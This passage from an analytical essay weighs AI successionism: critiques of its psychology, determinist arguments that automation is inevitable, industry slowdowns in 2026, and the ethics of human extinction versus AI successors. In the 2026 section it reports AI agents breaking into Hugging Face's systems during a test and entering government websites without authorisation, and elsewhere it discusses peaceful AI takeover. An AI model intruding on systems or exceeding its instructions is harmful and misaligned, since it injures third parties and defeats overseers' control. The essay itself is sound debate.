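These explanations fit some people much better than others. Sutton has spent much of his career in Alberta, far from San Francisco. Safetyism might help explain why someone would want AIs to govern, but Andreessen and the accelerationists detest bureaucracy. Reverence for mathematics is common among both people who worry about AI and people who welcome it. Laine says that having a history doesn't discredit an idea, and uses these influences to explain why people were ready to listen, which is about all they can explain.

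### The same story about AI safety

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, agreed that forces of this kind are powerful and underrated, but objected to Kulveit's approach. In the discussion of *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he called it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three separate posts: a neutral account of how ideologies spread, a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an account of how successionism spreads.

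Ngo also thought someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. People who warn about AI can see themselves as heroes too, with the fate of the world depending on them, and their community admires them for recognizing the danger. One commenter recalled that the economist Tyler Cowen had suggested that worrying about AI appeals to people partly because they feel they have a secret, high-stakes insight. Another reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* wondered whether being nearly certain of doom was the comfortable belief. More bad news hardly hurts someone who already expects the worst, and that person's own failures can't change the outcome much.

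In reply, Kulveit expressed similar concerns about the ideology of doom and mentioned notes for an essay on it, but thought others had already covered the subject well for the same readers. When Kulveit tried to explain the theory without an example, readers couldn't see the point. Any example would have been controversial, because explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it. Kulveit accepted that several examples would have been better than one.

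If the explanation weakens any ideology, true or false, then its effect on readers is not evidence of whether successionism is wrong. Another participant defended Kulveit by saying that people in the AI industry who openly want to replace humanity are dangerous, and that it is useful to know how someone becomes one of them. This is a good reason to study the psychology, but the argument assumes that they are mistaken.

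### People who were never distressed

One commenter thought Kulveit had wrongly assumed that successionists share Kulveit's feelings about AI. The commenter believed that most of them have simply absorbed the idea that progress is good and have never seriously considered the downside, so they have no fear or grief to relieve.

Kulveit's fifth tension is between faith in progress and warnings about AI. People who have that faith but have never taken the warnings seriously have no conflict to resolve. If most successionists are like this, their view comes from something closer to ordinary complacency, and Kulveit's advice to notice the pull of a comforting answer would not help them.

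The charge is harder to apply to a reader who supports a future shared with AI but does not work in the industry. This reader argued that people will sooner or later discover easy ways to destroy themselves, with or without AI's help, and that a powerful AI would be better than we are at surviving. Building one would therefore improve the chance that some intelligence remains in the solar system. The reader pointed out that someone who does not work in AI has no guilt to relieve about building it.

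Another commenter suggested that only the few people who both build AI and accept its dangers had any dissonance to resolve. Someone correctly replied that this covers only the first of the five tensions, but including the other four makes the theory harder to test. Almost anyone might feel sad about becoming obsolete or want to be on the winning side, so Kulveit could find a hidden motive for any believer.

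### When an explanation counts against a belief

A debunking explanation is an account of where a belief came from that weakens the believer's claim to have good reasons for it. It succeeds only if the person would have come to hold the belief whether or not it was true. Suppose you think it is noon because the station clock shows noon, and then you learn that the clock stopped at noon yesterday. It may still be noon, but you have lost your reason to think so, because the clock would have shown noon at any hour.

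If people accept successionism partly because it is comforting, the number of believers is weaker evidence that it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company has 1,000 employees, and that good arguments would persuade 100 of them to accept successionism if it were true but only 20 if it were false. Believers would then be five times as common if the view were true, so their number would be useful evidence. Now suppose the comfort of the view wins over another 200 people in either case. The totals become 300 and 220, a ratio of less than 1.4, so an outsider can learn very little from the number of believers, although the arguments that persuaded the first 100 are no weaker.

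Moral beliefs are harder to test in this way. If a world of happy AIs is as good as a world of happy people, it is hard to say what it would mean for that to be false while everything else stayed the same. A more practical test is whether believers would change their minds if the reasons changed. Faggella does fairly well on this test because he says a successor must be conscious. Someone who only wanted comfort from building AI would have no reason to add a condition that the AI might fail.

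One commenter worried that explaining views almost entirely by the comfort they bring undermines nearly all belief, not only successionism. Kulveit answered that many ideas spread because they are plainly useful, such as the rule to stop at a red light, and that successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or solve a practical problem. Ethics and the far future are so difficult that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. Kulveit added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism in question, and that competent philosophers see clear mistakes in them.

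This is the best part of Kulveit's case because it addresses the quality of the arguments. The claim about philosophers needs care, though, because the philosopher Derek Shiller endorses replacement and Julian Savulescu was at least open to something similar. Shiller could be wrong, but a critic has to show where his argument fails, and a theory about anxious engineers doesn't do that.

The difficulty of ethics is also a problem for opponents of successionism. Evolution would probably have made us fond of our own species whether or not humans mattered more than other beings, so a successionist can debunk the belief that they do. This argument largely doesn't apply to Panickssery, because she only states a preference.

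### Barnett's change of view

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit applied the charge to Mechanize, Barnett's company, calling one of its blog posts a fine example of what happens when "smart people do evil things" and their minds supply justifications. Another commenter doubted this because, as far as they knew, the founders had held similar views well before they started the company, so the views could not have come from a wish to defend it.

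Kulveit then pointed to Barnett's 2023 comment calling a gradual loss of human control "very bad". Barnett had thought this scenario somewhat likely and wasn't sure what to do about it, since it could happen even if alignment went almost perfectly. By 2025 he and his co-founders wanted to help bring about full automation sooner.

Kulveit also noticed that the 2025 essay argued for inevitability without returning to a reason for hope that Barnett had given in 2023. Barnett had said then that people could use AI to see the danger coming and ask it how to limit the harm, and that this was the main reason he put the chance of the scenario at no more than 50 percent. Kulveit thought the omission strengthened the charge, because someone looking for a justification would be likely to forget the considerations that undermined it.

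Barnett agreed that his views had changed on a number of questions but said Kulveit was reading too much into one comment. He cited another of his comments from 2023, in which he wrote that "AI takeover" was an ambiguous term and that a peaceful takeover, with AIs gaining legal rights and people hiring them to run society, would be good. He said he had worded the first comment badly, and that he wanted to speed up AI because the medical advances could save billions of lives.

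The second comment is strong evidence for Barnett on the most important point, because it shows that he had already distinguished violent from peaceful takeover in 2023, and that distinction is central to his present position. If he had drawn it only after Kulveit challenged him, it would look much more like an excuse. The comment doesn't explain why the hopeful argument disappeared from the later essay, but people writing to persuade often leave out what doesn't suit their case, and this essay had three authors.

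Causation could also run the other way. People who already think automation will be good are more likely to start a company to automate labour, and the company then gives them further reasons to keep thinking so. Barnett's record isn't enough to separate these effects, and one man's comments can't support a conclusion about successionists in general.

### Does dissonance change people's minds?

Kulveit's theory relies on cognitive dissonance, a psychological theory that has come under doubt in recent years. In the usual laboratory test, the induced-compliance experiment, researchers get people to write an argument against their own opinion. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel they chose to do this will reduce their discomfort by moving their opinion toward what they wrote, because they can't blame anyone else for the inconsistency. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large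 effect in 1983, but with only ten students in each group.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In nearly all the laboratories, the students learned that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for the rise. A second group did the same after the experimenter reminded them that they were free to refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, proposed other policies for the university to consider. Most students had given their opinion of the rise at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how far their opinions moved.

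| What students wrote | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Average rise in support | Felt conflicted (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments against their own view, by choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Arguments against their own view, as instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Suggestions on other topics, by choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

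The reminder made students feel much freer but made no difference to their opinions. Students who argued for the fee rise ended up about half a point more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else, a small but consistent effect.

They had also felt more conflicted while writing, as the theory predicts. But among students who argued for the rise by choice, those who felt most conflicted liked it least afterward. Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort changed people's minds. The researchers asked about discomfort only after the opinion question, so students who had already changed their minds may have remembered less of it.

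The students may have persuaded themselves just by thinking up arguments. The researchers couldn't rule this out, though they thought dissonance better explained the conflict the students felt. Critics of successionism could also use self-persuasion to support their case. An AI developer who spends years explaining why AI will be wonderful may come to believe it without any guilt or grief to escape. This would also explain why some successionists never felt distressed.

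Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the same data in *From the illusion of choice to actual control* (2024) and reached a conclusion more favourable to the original theory. They ignored what the experimenter had said and looked at how free each student reported feeling. Students who argued against their own view changed their opinion only if they reported a high degree of freedom. However, the students reported how free they had felt after giving their final opinion. Someone who had come to support the fee rise might well remember having felt free to refuse, so the change of mind could have produced the feeling of freedom.

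*When Replication Fails*, the original researchers' reply to their critics, describes widespread problems in dissonance research, including studies with too few participants to detect the effects being tested.

A second standard test, the free-choice experiment, has a separate fault. People rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) drew attention to an earlier criticism of this method. Ratings are imprecise, so a person who gives two paintings the same score may already prefer one of them. The choice reveals that preference, and the second rating can then reflect it more accurately even if the preference hasn't changed.

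The theory's most famous real-life case has held up even less well. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger and two colleagues described the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted a great flood on 21 December 1954 and said flying saucers would rescue her group. According to the book, when nothing happened, the believers became more convinced and began seeking converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used newly opened archives to show that the group had been seeking converts well before the date and gave up the belief soon after it. Martin recanted. Kelly concludes that the three psychologists knew their central claims were false, and adds that later studies of other failed prophecies mostly found that enthusiasm declined.

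The research gives Kulveit much less support than the theory's fame suggests, though it doesn't rule out rationalisation. Writing about tuition fees for five minutes puts far less strain on people than building something that might kill their families. But Martin's followers show that people under this kind of strain can also give up the belief, and an engineer who can't bear the builder's dilemma can resign.

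### Dated records

Some readers thought Kulveit's meme vocabulary added little. One asked how much would be lost by talking about ordinary motivated reasoning instead. Another complained that most people interested in memes want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong, and so never make predictions that could fail.

Kulveit predicts that the pressure toward motivated reasoning is greatest among people closest to AI development. The best way to check this would be to compare what people wrote about succession before and after they joined AI companies, since the competing explanations predict different patterns. Many of them posted on public forums for years under their own names, so much of the material already exists.

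| Explanation | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from dissonance | No more favourable than similar people elsewhere | More favourable, especially those who had been most worried |
| Self-persuasion | No more favourable than similar people elsewhere | More favourable, especially those who argue for AI in public |
| Like-minded people take the jobs | Already more favourable | Little change |
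| Persuasion by good arguments | Depends on which arguments they have met | Changes when they meet new arguments, as it does for people outside |

Researchers would need a comparison group, because opinions about AI have shifted everywhere as the systems have improved. They could study people who turned down a job offer, though some may have refused because of their views. People who narrowly missed getting a job would be a better comparison, since they wanted the same work and differ mainly in not having done it. Following employees who leave would also help. If the job had been sustaining the belief, some of them should drop it once they no longer need it, provided they haven't kept their shares.

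Public posts have a serious limitation as evidence because they record only what people are willing to say. An employee might become more sympathetic to succession but keep quiet to protect the company, or might have held the view all along and started talking about it only after finding colleagues who agreed. Confidential surveys, repeated with the same people every year, would partly address this. Researchers could also ask how frightened or sad people felt about AI before asking what they thought of succession, to see whether the distress came first.

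## The charge of fatalism

The belief that AI will replace humans could be true even if people find it comforting. Sutton calls succession "sure to happen", and Faggella thinks human rule is bound to end. Critics mainly object that people who want to build the technology pass off such forecasts as moral arguments, and so avoid defending their decision to build it.

Barnett and his Mechanize co-founders make the most detailed case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They defend a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and societies adapt to it. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Their essay is about automating all human work, not replacing humanity, but such automation would remove much of what Kulveit and colleagues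 think makes governments and companies serve people.

### From aluminium to AI

The argument has four premises:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, which limits the order in which people can invent things.
2. Once the earlier technologies exist, somebody soon invents the next.
3. Attempts to prevent a technology fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
4. AI that replaces workers will eventually offer such advantages over AI that only helps them.

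Barnett and colleagues conclude that full automation will come, and that our only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it.

They rely heavily on inventions that different people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1937 a German and a British engineer each ran a jet engine, a month apart. Societies that had no contact also developed similar things. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had lived apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and the number zero.

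The aluminium example shows that no single inventor was indispensable. If Hall had died in 1885, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, and an engineer who turns down a job at Mechanize probably won't prevent automation either. But Hall and Héroult both wanted to solve the problem, and nobody was trying to stop them, so we can infer little from their success about what happens when many people would rather leave a problem unsolved.

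In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago disputes the history as well. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decided before anyone's birth who would be saved. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although handcarts would have saved a lot of carrying. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nothing so complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. A determinist can reply that wheels and gears were eventually adopted, though in the Greek case that took about fifteen centuries.

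Barnett and colleagues support the premise about prevention with three examples of failed controls. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing but could not stop Protestantism from spreading. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

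In all three cases the technology already existed, and a government was trying to control who had it or how they used it. Britain wanted to keep its machines and stop other countries from getting them. Stopping anyone from building a new technology is a different task, and it may be easier with advanced AI, because training requires enormous computing centres that are hard to hide. Once trained, however, the AI is software, and thieves can copy it as easily as people copied encryption programs.

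Even existing technologies don't always spread quickly. One commenter on the essay gave the example of silk. China kept the method of making it from spreading west for centuries after the Silk Road opened, despite the fortune outsiders could have made from it. The commenter acknowledged that controlling a technology was different then.

The last premise is the most persuasive. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago replies that millions of people will pay for AI that keeps them employable, and that investment could make such AI competitive, as it did with solar power. Drago co-founded a company that builds this kind of AI, so both sides of the argument have a commercial interest. One weakness of the solar comparison is that a solar panel produces the same electricity as a coal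 plant without needing coal, whereas an AI that assists a worker still needs the worker, who has to eat and sleep.

### Stockpiles, clones and closed ports

Critics cite several cases in which people did limit a powerful technology. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

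Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons in support of their view, arguing that countries built and kept them despite international efforts to limit them because nothing else is nearly as powerful. They are right on the narrow point that humanity cannot forgo a decisive technology. Cutting the global stockpile from 70,000 warheads to 12,000 gave up little military advantage, since a few hundred could destroy any country, and nine countries still have them. But this history also shows that people can control how many dangerous things they build and whether they use them, which is much of what critics want for AI.

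They treat nuclear power differently. Regulation nearly ended its growth in the United States, but they say this was possible only because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power could do the same job for about the same price.

Barnett and colleagues find human cloning harder to explain, and call it an apparently genuine counterexample. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues answer that one generation is too short a test, and that cloning would take decades or even centuries to bring a meaningful competitive advantage. This is reasonable, since a cloned genius would take twenty years to grow up. One reader argued that the advantage could be larger, because a country could in principle raise millions of copies of its best mathematicians. The reader also noted that delaying superintelligence by a generation might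 be very useful, so in allowing that a technology can be held back that long, Barnett and colleagues concede something many critics would gladly accept.

Another commenter mentioned Japan, which did fairly well for a long time without pursuing every available technology. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted contact with foreigners from the 1630s until American warships arrived in 1853. Barnett and colleagues say that any nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. They don't discuss Japan, but it did fall behind, and then had to open its ports to countries with better guns. Its policy lasted more than two hundred years because Japan was an island nation that stronger countries mostly left alone. A country that refused AI today could not expect to be left alone that long.

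Drago complains that no example could count against the theory. The essay starts by claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever we choose, and later limits this to technologies with overwhelming advantages. If people successfully resist a technology, a determinist can say that its advantages must have been too small. To make the claim testable, somebody would have to rate the advantages of technologies without knowing their history, then check whether people had ever held back the highly rated ones.

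### From "will" to "should"

When people say that AI will replace us anyway, they may be making any of four claims:

- **It will happen.** This is a forecast of what people will do.
- **Nobody can stop it.** This is about what people could do if they tried.
- **Hastening it is good.** This is about what somebody should do now.
- **The result is good.** This is a judgement about the world that automation leads to.

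If nobody can stop automation and people keep working on it, it will happen. But even if it will happen, people may still be able to stop it, just as a smoker may be certain to smoke tomorrow and still be able to quit. Similarly, many gloomy forecasts about AI predict that governments won't cooperate but don't show that they couldn't.

Neither the forecast that AI will replace humans nor the claim that nobody can stop it gives anyone a reason to help it happen. Every patient will eventually die, but doctors don't treat that as a reason to hasten death. Even if the result would be good, that doesn't show that hurrying is good, because a bridge worth building can still collapse if the builders rush. It is sometimes right to hasten a bad result, for instance when someone more reckless would otherwise get there first, but anyone who uses this defence has to show that they are more careful than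 their competitors.

Barnett and colleagues know they need a moral premise, so in the last part of the essay they argue that full automation is desirable because it will bring abundance, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. The charge that they pass off a prediction as a moral argument is therefore partly unfair. But they spend only three paragraphs on this, and they say the benefits will likely far outweigh the harms without working out what the harms are. Drago points to one in Barnett's earlier writing, where Barnett guessed that there was a one in three chance that wages would fall within twenty years below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they would within a hundred. Barnett expects people to have other income, but he and his co-founders don't explain in this essay how people would get it.

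Drago also argues that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it, and compares them to Marx, who predicted a revolution but also wrote a pamphlet to start one. But recruiting is consistent with the view of Barnett and colleagues, who think the outcome is inevitable but that people can affect how soon it arrives. Their essay ends with a job advertisement inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable".

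If the speed isn't fixed, though, they are responsible for their effect on it. If Mechanize doesn't change when full automation arrives, the cures will arrive on the same day without it, and the company saves nobody. If it does bring the date forward, it can claim credit for the lives saved, but it also shares the blame for any harm that a later date would have prevented.

The essay itself grants that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology. That leaves more choices than hastening automation or waiting for others to start it.

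### The same machine, twenty years apart

When a technology arrives can matter even if its arrival is inevitable. Suppose machines that can do every job are certain to come, and people can affect only whether they arrive in 2030 or 2050. A lorry driver who is 45 in 2030 would lose twenty years of wages if they arrive then, but would be 65 and ready to retire if they arrive in 2050. Suppose also that in 2038 researchers will discover a reliable way to tell when an AI is deceiving them. Machines that arrive in 2030 would work for eight years before anyone could check them, while those that arrive in 2050 could be checked from the start with a test that is already twelve years old.

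The delay also means that people will die of diseases the machines would have cured, and any full comparison has to weigh those deaths against the risk of moving too soon. The extra years also do little good if researchers and governments waste them. Still, inevitability doesn't settle whether to delay. As one commenter put it, a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can stop because the driver brakes gently or because it hits a wall, and the difference matters to the passengers.

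People could also influence the terms on which the machines arrive, such as who owns them, who pays for the damage they do, and whether everyone gets a share of the income. Drago thinks the order of events matters, because companies that make AI to assist workers can find customers while workers still earn wages. If mass automation comes first, those customers may have no money.

### How a forecast becomes a reason to race

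In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied why people believe AI will transform society. They call these people transformationalists. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is certain, and weak ones think it is only likely.

Fisher and Severini trace the strong view to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge declared that a technological "singularity" was coming and said that how it came was not important. Ten years later he gave three reasons: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines will design better ones, and people will stop at nothing to get a competitive advantage. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then extended the pattern back to the Big Bang. He argued that individual technologies level off, but each is replaced by one that improves faster, so progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

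Claims of this kind can reappear as expert opinion. In his 2014 book, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of AI researchers instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those researchers had already absorbed the same ideas. People who think human-level AI is a silly subject are also less likely to answer a survey about it.

Fisher and Severini say that to be certain of the transformation, you would have to be sure that intelligence doesn't require biology, that past trends are a good guide over very long periods, and that progress will continue to be exponential. They think this takes something closer to faith than science. AI has improved so much since they wrote in January 2025 that doubts about whether machines can do expert work carry far less weight, but their objection to certainty about the long run is as strong as it was.

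Fisher and Severini argue that if companies and governments think somebody is bound to build AGI, each has a strong reason to build it first. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

A bank run works the same way. If everyone expects the bank to fail, everyone withdraws their money and it fails, as they expected. One depositor can't stop the run by staying calm, just as one company can't end the AI race by losing faith in it. But governments have largely prevented bank runs by guaranteeing deposits, which removed the reason to rush.

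### Wishful thinking on the other side

Critics also rely on hopeful predictions. Kulveit replied to the Mechanize essay that new coordination technology might help humanity get better at acting together, and that humanity could then choose which technologies to develop. One commenter called this wishful thinking, saying that such a change might take 100 or 500 years and that the problem has to be solved within 10 to 50. Another thought the people working on coordination had almost no chance of winning the race.

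These objections are strong against anyone who is counting on civilisation becoming wiser in time, but weaker against modest measures, since governments have long regulated dangerous technologies without becoming wise.

The charge of fatalism also does not address Barnett's argument that faster medical progress could save lives. He has added that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the chance of a violent AI takeover, which he considers low. Either claim could be wrong, but neither depends on automation being inevitable.

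### What the companies did in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading companies wanted to slow AI development but thought it too risky for any company to do so alone. More than 1,200 employees signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for limiting the pace, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race".

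Companies then did slow parts of their work. During an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

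On a single Saturday in September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

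All these pauses followed accidents or warning signs, so they might show only that companies stop when something goes wrong. Anthropic's next delay is better evidence of choice. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, until at least January 2027. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

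None of this refutes Barnett and colleagues, who allowed for delay. Most of the companies' research continued through the August pause, and the twenty years in the example above are more than 170 times as long as Anthropic's minimum delay of six weeks. But companies with a lot of money at stake did give up time to their rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of a stream that always takes the easiest path.

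In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects fatalism about the dangers of AI. He says the risks depend heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, so it is a mistake to treat the odds of disaster as fixed. Yet he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. American companies don't have that long, because they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.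 If China's government were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

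## The charge that the view condones human extinction

Barnett thinks a long slowdown of the kind Lifland favours would itself be a disaster, because AI could have saved some of the people who would die during it. His critics suspect that anyone in a hurry to build a technology that may kill everyone must be fairly comfortable with human extinction. This is the most serious accusation critics make against successionists, and it is true of far fewer of them than the label suggests.

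### Intending it, accepting it, risking it

A government that dams a river to drown the village below intends the villagers' deaths. If it only wants the electricity but knows the villagers will drown, it accepts their deaths. If it builds a cheap dam with a one in fifty chance of bursting, it tolerates a risk that they will die. A minister who says that losing the village would be less terrible than losing the whole province has done none of these things, though the villagers may wonder how that view will affect the minister's decisions when money is short.

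Shiller intends human extinction and argued that humanity should engineer it, though the argument doesn't require killing anyone. Critch's definition of successionism covers people who foresee extinction and accept it. Barnett tolerates a higher risk of extinction than his critics would, and he doesn't consider extinction the worst outcome. "Condone" is a fair word for intending or accepting extinction. It is fair for tolerating a risk only if the risk is unreasonable, since everyone who drives tolerates some risk of killing somebody.

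The view that extinction is not the worst possible outcome is more respectable than it sounds. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres sorts views about extinction into three families. Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about, including the pain, fear and early deaths. Further-loss views add the loss of everything humanity might have gone on to do. Pro-extinctionist views hold that our disappearance would be better on balance. Someone with an equivalence view can regard the killing of eight billion people as the worst crime imaginable without thinking that the absence of humans afterwards makes it any worse.

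### Three claims in Barnett's writing

In February 2025 Barnett defended his recent posts in his long-running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020). David Mathers replied that the posts were useful but seemed to slide between three claims:

- Human extinction might be fine if it led to higher utility, meaning roughly more wellbeing in total.
- We should care about people harming humanlike, sentient AIs as much as we care about AIs harming people.
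- The benefits of AI to people now alive outweigh the risks, and moral views that would pause over a tiny risk, for the sake of future people, themselves imply that extinction might be fine.

Mathers found the claims about harming AIs and about present benefits reasonable, but thought the claim that extinction might be fine was close to a Nazi view, on which genocide is acceptable if the replacements produce more utility. Barnett's appeal to AIs' moral standing made Mathers suspect that the argument implied such a view. If AIs can suffer, we shouldn't torture them, but that is no reason to rush to create them at some risk to everyone alive, unless their happiness can make up for our deaths. Mathers did not think Barnett meant to say this.

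Barnett answered that it would be a "devastating tragedy" if every human died. He said he keeps bringing up medical breakthroughs because he values human lives, including his own. He denied only that extinction by AI would be *astronomically* bad. Mathers called this answer very helpful. Another participant had read Barnett as thinking that extinction might be fine, but said this could be a misunderstanding.

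Some of Barnett's earlier writing had invited the charge. In February 2024 he argued that total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, seems to favour speeding up AI on some plausible assumptions, because an enormous population of AIs could be preferable to a small population of humans. In that argument, the humans' deaths matter only because of the wellbeing they would lose. But two months later he wrote that he probably wouldn't cure ageing if doing so raised the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points. In May 2025 he added that his view was not an argument for "blind successionism".

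### The astronomical waste argument

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that the universe could support so many good lives, for so long, that losing this future would be vastly worse than reaching it late. Many people who worry about AI rely on some form of this "astronomical waste" argument. Ryan Greenblatt, who debated Barnett in the thread, estimated that getting AI a year sooner would increase the resources we could ever use by about one part in ten billion. By that estimate, cutting the chance of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 100 million years.

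Barnett accepts that the argument applies to asteroids, which would leave nobody behind. But an AI that outlived us could go on to build a civilisation among the stars. Barnett concludes that extinction by AI would be as bad as eight billion deaths but would not destroy all future value, so we shouldn't make unlimited sacrifices for a tiny reduction in its probability.

Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes made a similar distinction, using "x-risk" for threats to intelligent life that originated on Earth, human or artificial, and "hx-risk" for threats to humans. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* treats this as a way to play down human extinction. But Barnett's critics need the distinction too, because they disagree with him about how much of value would remain if only the AIs survived.

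### What a year of delay has to achieve

A short calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Let L be the lives lost to a delay, N the number of people alive, and V the value of the whole future after them, measured in lives. Let s be the share of V that an AI civilisation would preserve if humans died out. Extinction by AI then costs N + (1 − s)V. A delay pays for itself if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than

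L / (N + (1 − s)V)

The first case sets V at zero, so that only people now alive count. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths, which is 0.75 percent, or 1 in 133, of the 8 billion people alive. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9, but not if it lowered it only to 9.5.

When a large future is at stake, the required cut is usually much smaller. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows V or s. The 60 million figure also overstates the case for speed, because no AI will abolish death on the day it arrives.

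| Share of future value that AIs preserve (s) | Cut in risk needed if the future is worth 1 trillion lives | Cut in risk needed if it is worth 1 quadrillion lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 16,800 | 1 in 16.7 million |
| 50% | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 8.3 million |
| 90% | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 99% | 1 in 300 | 1 in 167,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 150 | 1 in 16,800 |
| 100% | 1 in 133 | 1 in 133 |

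Barnett's argument needs more than the claim that an AI civilisation would be worth a lot. If the future is worth a quadrillion lives and AIs would preserve 99.9 percent of it, the 0.1 percent lost is still a trillion lives, far more than the number of people alive. Christiano's rough guess that an unaligned AI would be worth a quarter as much as an aligned one gives about 1 in 12,600 even for the smaller future.

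Uncertainty doesn't help him either, because the s in the formula is an average. If you are 99 percent sure that AIs would do exactly as well as we would, and see a 1 percent chance that they would create nothing of value, your s is 99 percent. A year's delay is then justified if it cuts the risk by 1 in 300, or by 1 in 167,000 if you think the future is worth a quadrillion lives.

Above 100 percent, the extra value of an AI civilisation offsets the loss of human lives in the formula. If our future is worth a trillion lives and an AI civilisation would be 0.8 percent better, the improvement is worth 8 billion lives, which cancels the deaths of everyone alive. No reduction in the risk would then justify any delay. If the AI civilisation were better still, extinction would count as a gain, which is the view that appalled Mathers.

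Barnett avoids this conclusion because he is not a strict total utilitarian. He has written that he chooses to give substantial weight to people who already exist, and he opposes replacing anyone by force. Neither commitment comes from adding up wellbeing, so his description of his position as a straightforward application of utilitarian principles is misleading.

### Would AIs use the future well?

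Barnett thinks s could be high because conscious AIs that have learned from human writing will probably share many of our moral concepts. He also thinks humans have a poor moral record, citing slavery, genocide and factory farming. Ben Millwood, another participant in the thread, agrees that the record is terrible but thinks humans will eventually do enough good to outweigh it. He expects a typical unaligned AI to seize power for some trivial purpose and take no interest in moral philosophy.

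Greenblatt guessed that people who kept control might spend 10 to 20 percent of the universe's resources well, and thought AIs that took over would probably do worse. Barnett replied that spending the rest selfishly could do active harm. People today spend a great deal on factory-farmed meat and very little on relieving the animals' suffering. Greenblatt expected that harm to end, because the cheapest way to make meat with mature technology probably won't involve animals that suffer.

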